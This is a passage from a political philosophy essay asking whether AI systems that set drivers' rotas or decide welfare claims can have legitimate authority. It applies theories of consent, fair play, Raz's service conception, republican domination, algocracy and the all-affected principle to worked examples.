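Other defenders drop the idea that refusing means leaving. Cíbik (2022), in *Tacit consent and political legitimacy*, defines tacit consent as the absence of active dissent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent, which evidence can rebut. Under either view, a driver at the firm could withhold her consent by filing a grievance while she carried on working, which is much easier than quitting. But the drivers share the same lorries and shifts, so if 200 of them object, the firm can't easily run one rota for them and another for the remaining 800. It may have to settle the matter with the drivers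 as a group, as laws on informing and consulting staff already require in some places.

### Open-ended consent and its limits

Defenders of tacit consent can fairly point out that people often consent to open-ended authority. An army recruit does not know where she will be sent, and a singer who joins a choir does not know what the conductor will choose. Locke thought that joining a political society meant accepting whatever the majority decided, because an agreement that bound a man only to what he approved would be no agreement. Puryear adds that travellers accept the laws of foreign countries without having read them. Likewise, the driver couldn't predict the old manager's rotas, so being unable to predict the AI system's does not by itself void her consent.

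This reply is correct but incomplete, because open-ended consent still has limits. For Locke, the majority receives only the power necessary for the purposes for which people united.

Recent work on AI and consent suggests that such limits are hard to maintain. Pistilli and Trevelin describe three difficulties with consent to the use of personal data. A voice actor who agrees to a synthetic voice for audiobooks cannot foresee everything else the voice might be used to say. She may also be unable to withdraw, because her recordings have already shaped the model. And people who hand over their data may help build systems that later narrow their choices, for example by marking them as poor credit risks. The driver could face all three if her delivery records helped train the scheduler. She could not take them back when she quit, and they might be the reason for her low score.

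Consent is also harder to manage when an agent acts for someone in many steps. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares its user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another, while the first restaurant keeps the address. If the user withdraws permission halfway through a task, other agents may carry on as if they still had it. Asking the user to approve every step would not help much, because people would click through the requests as they do with cookie banners. The paper leaves open whose consent should govern an agent's effects on bystanders.

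Suppose the driver did agree in March to an AI system that sets shifts. In June the supplier replaces the model. In September the firm connects the system to another agent that allocates overtime, and by December the system is predicting which drivers are likely to resign. Each step looks like a small extension of scheduling. A human manager's job can grow this way too, but more slowly, and the drivers can see him doing the new work.

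One remedy is for the agreement to set limits on decisions instead of describing the system. The driver might accept any rota, however the firm produces it, that starts no shift before five, stays under 45 hours a week, appears two weeks ahead and uses no data from outside work. Anything else would need a new agreement. She can judge those terms without understanding the software, and they would still apply if the firm changed the model. Participants in Chowdhary and colleagues' study similarly wanted to give permission for particular functions and have regular chances to reconsider. Employees can therefore consent to an AI manager, but the firm has to ask them, and most drivers would need a union or something like one to negotiate the limits.

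Many people who live under such systems have never agreed to anything, even though they take the wages, use the roads or receive the payments. Simmons thinks that Locke confused consent with acts that can bind people as if they had consented. Someone who joins a baseball game may have to accept the umpire's calls out of fairness to the other players, even though she never agreed to accept them. Locke's traveller on the highway may owe something for a similar reason. Simmons also distinguishes actual consent from hypothetical consent, which means that a person would have agreed if asked. A firm that cannot show that its drivers agreed to the AI rota may still argue that they would have, or that they owe their share of the burdens of a scheme that benefits them.

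## Hypothetical consent and fair play

John Rawls made the best-known use of hypothetical consent in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides their own talents, wealth, tastes and convictions from them. Someone in this "original position" has no reason to favour the rich or the gifted, since she may turn out to be neither. Rawls argued that people would choose two principles: that everyone should have the greatest political liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and that inequalities of wealth or power are acceptable only if they benefit the worst-off.

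The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected in *The Original Position* (1973) that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose he would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned that it was worth far more. A court can't fairly make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have accepted that price on Monday. In another of his examples, two people playing poker notice in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The second player would surely have agreed to throw it in if someone had raised the possibility before the game. Dworkin argues that this imaginary agreement only draws attention to the real argument, that throwing the hand in is fair, and would add nothing if the player could answer that argument.

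Many defenders of hypothetical contracts accept this point but deny that it undermines their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* explains that Hobbes and Locke relied on people's power to bind themselves, whereas recent theorists try to find out what reasons people have by asking what they would agree to. These theorists use an imaginary agreement to test whether a rule is justifiable, without claiming that anyone has promised anything. Rawls called the original position a "device of representation", a reply that *The Original Position Revisited* (2010) discusses. The paper adds that people can have a duty to follow just principles without any agreement, because they have a natural duty of justice.

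Cynthia Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, points out that Dworkin's objection doesn't apply to most moral duties. Hardly anyone thinks that the ban on hurting people binds only those who have agreed to it. The objection applies where a duty would normally depend on actual consent, and a duty to drive a lorry at five on Tuesday morning looks like such a case. If the logistics firm shows that its drivers would have agreed to AI scheduling, it has some evidence that the scheme is reasonable, but it still has to explain why the drivers must follow it.

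The reason they would have agreed also matters. Dworkin imagines that he would have accepted the other player's rule only because he was desperate to play. If nobody demanded it at the time, he was lucky and owes nothing now. The firm may be right that its drivers would have accepted almost any system if the alternative had been losing their jobs. But that isn't evidence that the system is fair, because they would have agreed out of need for the jobs.

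### Would the drivers agree?

Suppose the old shift manager changed the rota four times a month and the AI system changes it once. The drivers get steadier shifts but lose the chance to argue with a manager. Most rarely argued, but that chance mattered a great deal to a driver with a sick daughter.

If the drivers know their own place in the firm, they will not all agree. A driver who lives alone and hates late changes will want the system. The father will oppose it, and so will a driver who used to drink with the manager and never worked a Sunday. Behind the veil of ignorance, the last driver would lose his reason for objecting, because he would not know that he was the manager's friend.

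Behind the veil, however, the answer depends on how cautious people are. Say that steadier shifts are worth 2 points a year to each driver, and that every year 50 of the 1,000 drivers have a crisis in which being unable to argue costs them 30 points. The economist John Harsanyi, who used a similar veil, held that rational people would assume an equal chance of being anyone and choose the highest average. The average gain from the system is

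2 − (50/1,000 × 30) = 0.5

so Harsanyi's drivers would accept it. Rawls's more cautious parties would look at the worst position. A driver in a crisis ends up at 2 − 30 = −28, so they would refuse.

Suppose the firm keeps a manager who can overrule the system in a crisis, and this takes half a point from each driver. Everyone then gains 1.5 points, and both groups would prefer this arrangement to the system alone. The numbers are invented, and Rawls designed the original position for the basic institutions of a society, not for a haulage firm. Even so, the exercise suggests that whether all the drivers could accept AI scheduling may depend on whether they can appeal to a human manager.

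Hypothetical consent is also easy to rig. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension in all such theories. Imaginary people who closely resemble real ones will disagree as real people do, but if they are too different, real people may see no reason to care what they choose. A firm that runs the exercise alone can get the answer it wants by making its imaginary drivers more or less cautious, though it could also ask its real drivers.

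### The unconscious patient

Sometimes there is nobody to ask. A patient arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion, which would normally require her consent. Most people think that the doctor may go ahead because she would have agreed. Even here, some philosophers argue that her imaginary consent does no work. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, sets out their argument, which in this case runs:

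1. The doctor may give the transfusion because the patient would have consented.
2. She would have consented because of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to go on living.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. So the doctor may give the transfusion because of the underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying it.

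Enoch grants the first four steps and rejects the last. He compares hypothetical consent to solubility. Several different physical structures might make a substance soluble in water. If they would all have the same effect on a living thing, a biologist explains that effect better by mentioning solubility than by describing one structure. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of fear of death, love of her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may treat her whatever her reason would have been, then what matters is that she would have consented.

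A second unconscious patient has just as much to gain from surviving, but she is a Christian Scientist who rejects transfusions on religious grounds. Enoch isn't certain that treating her would be wrong, but he is sure there is a reason against it that doesn't apply to the first patient. A third unconscious patient would have refused only because he is afraid of needles, and treating him seems fine. The Christian Scientist identifies with her belief, whereas the third patient may wish he didn't have his fear.

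Enoch concludes from such cases that real consent can protect two different things: "nonalienation", roughly being able to live by one's own deep commitments, and "sovereignty", having the last word on certain matters. Hypothetical consent can sometimes serve nonalienation, but not sovereignty. He imagines his daughter refusing to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. Salt has little to do with his deep commitments, but what he puts on his dinner is his decision, so she cannot justify refusing by saying that he would agree with her under better conditions. He thinks political authority is largely a matter of sovereignty, so hypothetical consent cannot establish it. A dictatorship could suit everyone's deep commitments and still give them no say.

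This distinction matters more if AI systems get good at predicting what people would choose. A scheduler that learns that a driver keeps the Sabbath, and never gives her Saturday shifts, accommodates a practice the old manager may have ignored. A claims system that keeps paying a woman who missed her eligibility review because she was in a coma does much the same as the doctor. But if the contract lets the driver decide whether to work a sixth day, a forecast that she would say yes does not settle the matter, even if such forecasts are right 99% of the time, because the firm can call and ask her.

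### When refusing would be wrong

David Estlund (2005) argues in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent* that consent theorists give refusal too much power. They accept that consent can be void, for example when it is coerced, but they let any refusal block authority, however spiteful. Estlund proposes that refusals can be void too. On his theory of "normative consent", if it would be wrong for someone to refuse a proposed authority, then in many cases she is under that authority as if she had agreed to it.

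Estlund's main example is a flight attendant who is trying to help the injured after a crash and tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund finds it implausible that he could escape the duty to obey by being despicable. She then orders him to fetch bandages, while he correctly thinks that they should secure drinking water first. He should still fetch the bandages unless the stakes are especially high. The attendant has authority, and isn't just giving good advice, because Joe has a duty to obey her even when she makes some mistakes.

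Joe would have the duty even if nobody had asked him to agree. Estlund reasons that if refusing would not have removed the duty, never having the chance to refuse doesn't remove it either. This makes the theory attractive to anyone who wants to use AI on people without consulting them.

Suppose that after an earthquake a government's AI system directs every available lorry, and it tells one driver to take water to a hospital across the river. The system tracks 300 lorries and dozens of damaged roads, which no official could do in time. If the driver refuses because she won't take orders from a computer, she seems no better than Joe. She may believe, correctly, that a nearer clinic needs the water more, but she should still have a duty to obey, as Joe does when the flight attendant makes a similar mistake. She would have no duty to drive over a bridge that she can see is cracked. The system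 might also decide which patient gets the last hospital bed, and the patient it places second could have a duty not to push in front. Estlund traces the flight attendant's authority to her training and her position. An AI system could be as capable as she is, and the government could give it the position by putting it in charge.

Routine welfare administration is a much harder case for the theory. The ministry could say that a claimant who insists on having an official decide her claim makes other people wait. If the queue were six weeks long and families were going hungry, insisting might be selfish. But the ministry can hire more officials by the spring, whereas the flight attendant can't recruit more crew before help arrives. The ministry can hardly accuse the claimant of wrongdoing because of a shortage it chose, especially if she fears an error that nobody will be able to explain.

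The ministry's best argument draws on what Estlund writes about taxes. If a state makes an honest and competent effort to share burdens fairly, it may be wrong to refuse its authority, even though it sometimes misjudges the shares. Likewise, a claimant can't reasonably reject every benefits office that makes mistakes, so she may have a duty to accept some fair and competent administration. The ministry would still have to explain why she must accept this AI system in place of the officials who did the job last year.

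Even then, the theory would not justify everything the ministry does. Estlund accepts that wrongful refusals often remain effective. If a friend has lent him her car several times and he won't lend her his, he is behaving badly, but she still may not take it. He does not know exactly how to separate refusals that remain effective from those that are void. But he observes that voiding a refusal of authority creates only a duty to obey and permits nobody to do anything, let alone interfere with a person or her property. A duty to obey could cover the ministry's order that a claimant send in a form, but stopping her payments does something to her and needs a separate justification.

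Edmundson (2011) argues that consent theories, including Estlund's, cannot claim enough of the virtues of ordinary consent to vindicate political obligation. The driver who obeys after the earthquake, for example, has not chosen who directs her. A critic might add that the authority comes entirely from the duty to accept it, which makes the argument circular. Estlund answers that whether someone ought to accept a new authority is a different question from whether she is already under one. A car owner may have no authority over a passenger, yet it would be wrong for the passenger to refuse a reasonable request to follow instructions about caring for the car. This answers the charge of circularity, but someone still has to show that there is a duty to accept authority, which is easy after a plane crash but not in the routine work of a benefits office.

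### Fair play

Fair play is the principle that those who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe a fair share of its burdens. In the *Crito*, Socrates refuses to escape from prison, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, one of his reasons is a fair-play argument. If he ignored his sentence, he would enjoy the benefits of other Athenians' obedience while refusing the burden of obeying. Simmons, in *Justification and Legitimacy*, credits the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart with the first concise statement of the principle. In *Are There Any Natural Rights?* (1955), Hart wrote that when people run a joint enterprise by rules and so restrict their own liberty, they have a right to similar restraint from those who have benefited. On this view, people owe the duty to the other participants, not to whoever issues the orders.

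Robert Nozick argued against the principle of fair play in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours set up a public-address system, and each spends one day running it, playing records and telling amusing stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. After 138 days your turn comes. Nozick thought you have no duty to give up the day, which may be worth more to you than a year of the broadcasts. He argued that people can't put you in their debt just by giving you things and then demanding payment.

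A natural reply is that the neighbour received the broadcasts but never really accepted them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* explains how Simmons used this distinction against fair-play arguments for obeying the state. Someone who calls an ambulance accepts a benefit. But everybody receives the security from police and national defence, whether they want it or not, so it is hard to say they accept it. If fair play requires acceptance, it covers too few of the state's benefits to explain a general duty to obey the law.

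The political theorist George Klosko denies that acceptance is always necessary. He distinguishes discretionary goods, such as entertainment, from "presumptive" goods, which everyone needs for an acceptable life. People who merely receive a presumptive good can owe their share if the good is worth that contribution to them and the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly. Protection from violence can pass this test, but Nozick's broadcasts fail it. Klosko's *Fairness Obligations and Non-acceptance of Benefits* also considers people who claim not to want what the state provides. People who reject national defence still receive it, so rejecting a public good like this has different implications from rejecting one they can go without.

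A driver who asks for and gets a Friday shift swap from the AI scheduler has accepted a benefit from it. A driver whose shifts became steadier without her asking has only received a benefit, somewhat like Nozick's neighbour with the window shut. Steadier shifts are welcome, but people can live acceptable lives without them, so Klosko's argument does not make up for her not having accepted them.

### Who is cooperating with whom?

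The drivers do cooperate with one another. If one of them misses her 5 a.m. shift on Tuesday, a colleague may have to work a double shift. She owes it to that colleague to turn up, whether a manager or an AI system wrote the rota, as long as the rota shares out the unpopular shifts fairly. The firm benefits from this duty.

It is harder to see what the driver owes the firm under the principle of fair play, beyond what her contract requires. The shareholders keep the money the firm saves by dismissing the shift manager, but they don't work the early shifts. The old manager also gave up evenings to cover for absent drivers, and the AI system makes no similar sacrifice. If the drivers lose their chance to argue and the shareholders keep the savings, the firm can't easily claim that steadier shifts make this a fair sharing of burdens. It would have a better case if it spent part of the savings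 on a manager who hears appeals.

Fair play doesn't forbid a driver from campaigning to get rid of the system while she works every shift, because she isn't taking advantage of anybody. She has a duty to do her part under the present rota, but that duty doesn't give the firm a right to keep the software that produced it.

The welfare system looks more like a cooperative scheme, since most people pay taxes at some point and anyone might need support. Claimants do their part by reporting their income honestly. Klosko's argument fits basic income support fairly well, because people who lose their livelihoods can't do without it. But they need the money itself, and the ministry could decide who gets it in many ways. Suppose that automation saves taxpayers £40 million a year and wrongly stops payments to 2,000 people, most of whom were too ill to answer a letter. The total savings might exceed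 the losses, but the losses would fall on a few people who could least afford them. Fair play would still require a claimant to declare her income honestly, but it would not require her to accept losing her payments so that taxpayers could save a few pounds each.

### Particular schemes and permanent ones

A hypothetical agreement is to something in particular, and it depends on what people know and what they are offered. Dworkin gives the example of a man who holds a betting ticket on a long shot. Before the race he might gladly sell it for twice what he paid, but nobody may take it from him at that price when his horse is about to win. Similarly, the drivers' imagined agreement to a scheduler would not cover new tasks that the firm later gave the scheduler.

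Hypothetical consent can justify some irreversible acts, such as giving a blood transfusion to an unconscious patient. But the patient makes her own decisions again once she wakes up, whereas a permanent handover to an AI system would leave people under its authority even after they had learned how it behaves. People behind a veil of ignorance might want to make a few rules, such as a ban on torture, very hard to change. It is harder to see why they would give up the power to replace a decision-maker when they don't know whether it will go on serving them.

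Estlund notes that many people deny that anyone can become a slave by agreeing to it, even sincerely. If real consent can't create complete and permanent authority over a person, imaginary consent is unlikely to do so. Normative consent also lasts only while refusal would be wrong. The flight attendant's authority over Joe therefore ends when the emergency does, as does the dispatch system's authority over the driver.

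A duty of fair play likewise lasts only while the scheme provides its benefits and shares its burdens fairly. If the terms became unfair and nobody could change them, people would lose this reason to comply, though they might have no practical way to stop complying.

The firm could still make a strong case for an AI rota with a stated scope, a right of appeal to a human and a review date. The government could make one for emergency dispatch that ends with the emergency. Much of the case would rest on results, such as steadier shifts or water that arrives sooner. Some philosophers think such results can establish authority directly, without relying on agreement or on a debt between participants.

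## Better decisions as a ground of authority

If an AI system decides welfare claims more accurately than officials do, perhaps it doesn't need the claimants' agreement at all. The best-known theory of this kind is Joseph Raz's "service conception", on which an authority earns its right to direct people by serving them. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asked what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer has two conditions, which Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, examines in detail. An authority is legitimate for a person if:

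1. She would probably conform better to the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by acting on those reasons directly. Raz called this the normal justification thesis.
2. The matter is one on which conforming to those reasons is better than deciding for herself. This is the independence condition.

In Placani's example, the board of a yacht club bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members want a well-run club, and the board is in a better position than any one of them to weigh the fun against the risks. Hardly anyone minds leaving that decision to someone else. Both conditions hold, so the ban binds even a member who would have decided differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has an example in which government psychologists could choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would choose himself. They meet the first condition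 but not the second, because it matters more that Alf chooses his own friends than that he has better ones.

The board is supposed to act mainly on reasons that the members already have, and the members then follow its rule instead of acting on those reasons directly. Consent plays no part in this account. But it supports authority only over people who would do better by following it, and only on the subjects where they would. Raz therefore doubted that states have as much authority as they claim.

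### Four errors in a hundred

Suppose that officials at the ministry decide 12 in 100 claims wrongly and the AI system decides 4 in 100 wrongly. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If the ministry handles 50,000 claims a year, the system would cut wrong decisions from 6,000 to 2,000, which is a very good reason to use it.

These figures do not show that the system meets Raz's first condition, because they compare it with officials, whereas Raz compares following an authority with relying on one's own judgment. Suppose that claimants who read the rules and worked out their own entitlements would get 30 in 100 wrong. Most of them would do better by accepting the system's answer, but also by accepting the officials' answer. A retired benefits lawyer who would get only 2 in 100 wrong has no such reason to defer to either. She may have a different reason, since Raz thought that political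 authorities owe much of their legitimacy to their ability to coordinate people, and no benefits system could work if all the claimants set their own payments. But that reason applies equally to any competent decision-maker.

A system that is better on average can also be worse for a particular group. Suppose that 90 of every 100 claims come from people with steady incomes and 10 from people whose earnings change every week. Officials get 12% wrong in both groups. The system gets 1 of the 90 and 3 of the 10 wrong, which is still 4 errors in 100. But its error rate for people with irregular earnings is 30%, two and a half times that of the officials. On Raz's account, it could therefore have authority over a nurse on a fixed salary but not over a window cleaner with irregular earnings. The ministry could send the 10 claims from people with irregular earnings to officials, who would get 1.2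 wrong on average, reducing the total to 2.2 errors in 100.

Where both conditions do hold, the claimant has a real duty to follow the system's rulings. She already has a reason to take only the money that the law allows her. If the system rules that she must repay £300, she may have to repay it even if the ruling is wrong, because if rulings bound people only when they were correct, everyone would have to judge for themselves again. Raz made an exception for clear mistakes, such as a ruling that she is dead, so she need not accept those, and she can also appeal.

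This does not mean she must let the system choose her job or tell her whether to move in with her boyfriend, even if its forecasts of these things are excellent. Those choices are more like Alf's friendships. And as with Estlund's normative consent, a duty to accept a ruling does not mean that the ministry may enforce it.

Raz added that people must be able to know that an authority meets the conditions. A claimant cannot observe an error rate, but independent auditors could recheck 500 claims a month and publish the results for each type of income. Placani doubts that even good evidence is enough, because a claimant who would do better by following the system has a reason to act as if it had authority, which is different from a reason to believe that it does. Placani seems to ask for more than most people need from an authority, but is right that Raz's theory relies on people's beliefs and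 not only on their behaviour.

The problem is much worse for a system far more capable than its auditors. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on rule by superintelligent AI, points out that Raz's account applies where people can judge an authority's performance independently. Auditors can count a system's mistakes when they can work out the right answers themselves. If an AI system ran economic policy by methods that no economist understood, people could see whether unemployment fell, but they could not tell whether a different policy would have done better.

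### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that whoever knows best has the right to rule, and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) finds that theorists writing on automated decisions often make a similar mistake by confusing legitimacy with accuracy, expertise, fairness or efficiency.

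A system can be an authority on a subject without being an authority over anyone. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) discusses a definition of an "epistemic authority" as someone or something that a person correctly believes to have superior knowledge in some field. If a claimant calculates that she is due £412 and a reliable system calculates £385, she has a good reason to check her sums, but it takes a further argument to show that she has a duty to accept £385. Likewise, if a neighbouring country's system applied the same rules with only 3 errors in 100, nobody would think that the claimant should obey that system instead. Raz's critics often object that the service conception leaves out the special connection between a government and the people it governs, and Raz considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply it.

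The political philosopher Thomas Christiano makes the point with a grimmer case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he is so incompetent that he will slow production. By following their orders, he does better at what he already has reason to do, so Raz's first condition seems to give the Nazis authority over him. To avoid this result, Nathan Adams proposes that an authority must also be trustworthy and must recognise the responsibility that comes with giving orders. A ministry could meet that requirement, but it is unclear what it would mean for a claims system to meet it.

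Estlund thinks that the fallacy lacks a premise, such as that whoever knows best may rule. In a debate in the online magazine Cato Unbound (2006), he objected that this premise would give Catholics a right to rule everyone else if Catholicism were true. He proposed that expertise supports authority only if all reasonable points of view could accept that the expert is one. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". But Estlund does not defend majorities merely for being larger. He also notes that if only fairness mattered, a coin toss would do as well as an election. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth.

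The best defence of the AI system is that no one needs to claim that it has authority of its own. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, separates two claims that people tend to confuse: that people must obey experts because they are experts, and that experts should fill positions whose authority comes from somewhere else. The ministry can rely on the second claim, since its powers come from a statute and the low error rate is only its reason for giving the work to the AI system. This fits with how law works, since legal authority always depends on a norm that confers the power, as *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) observes.

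I think this reply succeeds against Estlund, but it gives up the original idea that better decisions can replace consent or some other source of authority. Better decisions now need such a source, so the ministry must again argue that its own right passes to an obedient system.

Viehoff's answer to anyone who still defends the first claim is that obeying an expert helps only if people can identify the expert's directives more reliably than they can judge the matter themselves. In politics they usually can't, because they disagree about who the experts are. Published audits could solve this problem for claims decided under a fixed rule, but not for the question of how generous the rule should be, because the auditors would first have to agree on the right answer.

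### The kind master

Philosophers in the republican tradition object to power that nobody controls, however well its holder uses it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) uses Philip Pettit's definition of domination, under which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in choices that the other could otherwise make. A slave whose master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could start at any time, and the slave will probably spend a good deal of effort keeping him happy.

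On this view, a low error rate, like the master's kindness, does not remove domination. If the ministry can change how the system treats claimants whenever it likes, and answers to nobody, it dominates even a claimant it has paid correctly every month for ten years. Hamilton's own examples are social media and advertising, and he proposes giving people ways to hold algorithms and their developers accountable.

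Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that automation could reduce domination. As Hamilton reports, they give three reasons: algorithms have no will of their own, they remove the need for human discretion in applying rules, and hunger and pride don't make their decisions worse. But Sparks and Jayaram attach a condition. If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, citizens must have equal influence over the bank's officials, so that customers can challenge decisions and the algorithm does not simply carry out its creators' will.

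That condition matters more than the three reasons. Automation takes power from the clerk and gives greater power to whoever sets the system's thresholds. The clerk could be unpleasant to perhaps 30 people a week, whereas the person setting the thresholds can change the treatment of 50,000 claimants in an afternoon.

This does not make every such system oppressive, since republicans accept interference that is controlled by the people it affects. Pettit gives the example of an alcoholic who may be grateful to someone for locking the drinks cupboard. The same software could run without dominating anyone if the ministry had to publish every change in advance and claimants could get a court or parliament to stop it. Making the software more accurate would not achieve this.

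### Rule by algorithm

The philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), objects to a system of government that people can neither understand nor take part in. "Algocracy" is a term from sociology, which he uses for government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do in the process. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
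2. Increasing reliance on algorithms limits how far people can do either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to wherever there is space on a shelf. The workers know that this saves space and time, but they need the software to find anything. He fears that public decisions could likewise rely at first on systems that are easy to follow and eventually on systems that nobody understands.

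He would not be satisfied if people knew only a system's general purpose, such as picking out likely tax evaders. He thinks that if the state is to treat people as moral equals, they must be able to examine and question the factors the system uses, though not every detail of the code. Seth Lazar makes the related demand that reasonably competent members of a community be able to determine whether those with power are using it legitimately. For Lazar, this means the powerful must be able to explain their decisions, including the computational tools behind them.

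Danaher treats the loss of understanding as a cost to weigh against the benefits of these systems, which can catch tax evasion that understaffed agencies miss and might avoid some of the biases of human officials. He does not conclude that governments should dismantle them. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) offers a stronger reply, arguing that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of duties and rights. A minister who conceals his reasons may be breaking a duty to the public, but an algorithm does not seem to have such duties, so the standards for human rulers apply to it with somewhat less force.

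The reply is strongest against an imagined state governed by algorithms alone, but the welfare ministry can't escape its duties by using a tool that has none. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe "duties of consideration" to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. If a claimant missed an appointment because of her father's funeral, the ministry arguably owes it to her to take that into account. It can't be confident that it did so if it doesn't know what the system did with the information.

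### What a better system could fix

Engineers and ministries could change some of the features behind these complaints. Danaher wrote before chatbots could explain a ruling in plain language and answer questions about it. A fluent explanation may not match how a system reached its decision, but a more faithful one would answer much of the complaint that claimants cannot follow the reasons. An appeal would let a claimant take part in her own case and might correct an error. Danaher worries that human review would mostly hand power to the experts who understand the algorithms, since few claimants could assess them unaided. That is a real problem, although claimants already rely on lawyers and advice workers to understand the benefit rules.

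Appeals are less effective at finding patterns. If the system fails people with irregular earnings, each person sees only their own refusal, and a tribunal may reverse a few without noticing what they have in common. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* argues that legitimacy can fail across many decisions even if no single decision crosses a threshold for concern. It proposes an institution that can detect such patterns and has the power to correct them. The ministry could set up such an institution without changing the software.

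Better software cannot answer Estlund's question, give claimants control over the ministry, or make it right to take over a choice that people should make for themselves, as with Alf's friends. Participation may be the hardest part of Danaher's first premise to satisfy, if taking part has value beyond catching mistakes. A claimant who thinks that sickness benefit is too low wants to help decide the rule, not correct an error in her claim, and a system that applied the existing rule correctly in every case would still give her no say in it.

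## The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. The claimant who wants to help decide how generous sickness benefit should be can appeal to this principle. On this view, a decision-maker's right to decide depends partly on whether the people affected had a say, though they don't have to agree with the result.

The principle goes back to a maxim in Justinian's Code, a sixth-century collection of Roman law, that all must approve what touches all alike. This was a rule of private law about guardians. When several guardians were jointly responsible for a ward, they could end the arrangement only if all of them agreed, but they did not need the agreement of the ward, who was most affected.

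Fung and Gray (2024) note in *The All-Affected Principle* that many people credit the political scientist Robert Dahl with the principle's modern version, under which everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government. Dahl thought it was probably the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had odd consequences. A Latin American friend had suggested to him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results mattered so much to them. Later writers have also applied the principle to companies, charities and families, so it may cover the logistics firm as well as the ministry.

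### Who decides who is affected?

Suppose a firm's AI system proposes closing a depot, and the firm wants everyone affected to vote on the proposal. If the depot closes, its 80 drivers lose their jobs, so they clearly should have had a vote. If it stays open, nothing changes for them, and on a strict reading of the principle they had no claim to one. So the firm can't determine who should vote until it knows the result.

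The political theorist Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the vote should go to everyone a decision could possibly affect. This avoids defining the electorate by the result of its own vote, but it makes the electorate enormous. A body that sets its own agenda could decide almost anything, so it could affect almost anyone. Goodin accepted that, in principle, nearly everybody in the world should have a vote on nearly everything.

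The boundary problem is the difficulty of deciding who should belong to a self-governing group. The group cannot simply vote on the question, because someone must first decide who may take part in that vote. Frederick Whelan, who named the problem in 1983, concluded that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries. *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) gives the example of Northern Ireland. A referendum held there, or across the whole United Kingdom, might support the present border, but an Irish nationalist would reply that the choice of electorate had already determined the result.

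Arrhenius answers Whelan by treating the principle as an ideal rather than a procedure for holding votes. A utilitarian can keep her promises without calculating everyone's happiness each time, and occasionally check whether promise-keeping makes people happier. Likewise, we can use the principle to identify a badly drawn electorate without assembling a new one for each decision. Arrhenius imagines that the United States holds a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. Fallout from the Nevada desert would harm Americans, while fallout from a site near the border would blow into Mexico. Americans, who each have an equal vote, choose the border site, and the people in Mexico who would fall ill have no vote.

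This answers Whelan well, but someone still has to apply the ideal. At the firm, that would be the board, which would probably prefer to count few people as affected.

### Affected or subjected

The all-subjected principle is narrower. It gives a say to everyone whom a decision coerces or legally binds, but not to people it affects only in other ways.

The firm's employed drivers come under both principles because the system tells them when to work and can dismiss them. A driver who ignores the rota breaks her contract and may lose her income, so she is subject to the firm in a weaker sense, even if only a state really coerces people because the firm can't send anybody to prison.

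The customers are only affected. If their parcels arrive late, they can complain or use another company. The people who live beside the depot are also only affected, although lorries leaving at four in the morning may matter far more to them than a late parcel does to a customer. The contractors are harder to classify. Contracts that let self-employed couriers decline any job make them look like outsiders. But if the system quietly offers less work to couriers who decline, they have to obey it almost as promptly as the employees do.

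The narrower principle is attractive where authority is concerned, because it makes sense that people who must follow orders should have a special claim to help make them. The driver has to follow the rota, for example, but the customer doesn't have to do anything. But Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, objects that the narrower principle ignores serious effects on people who are not under orders, such as the effects of trade or climate change.

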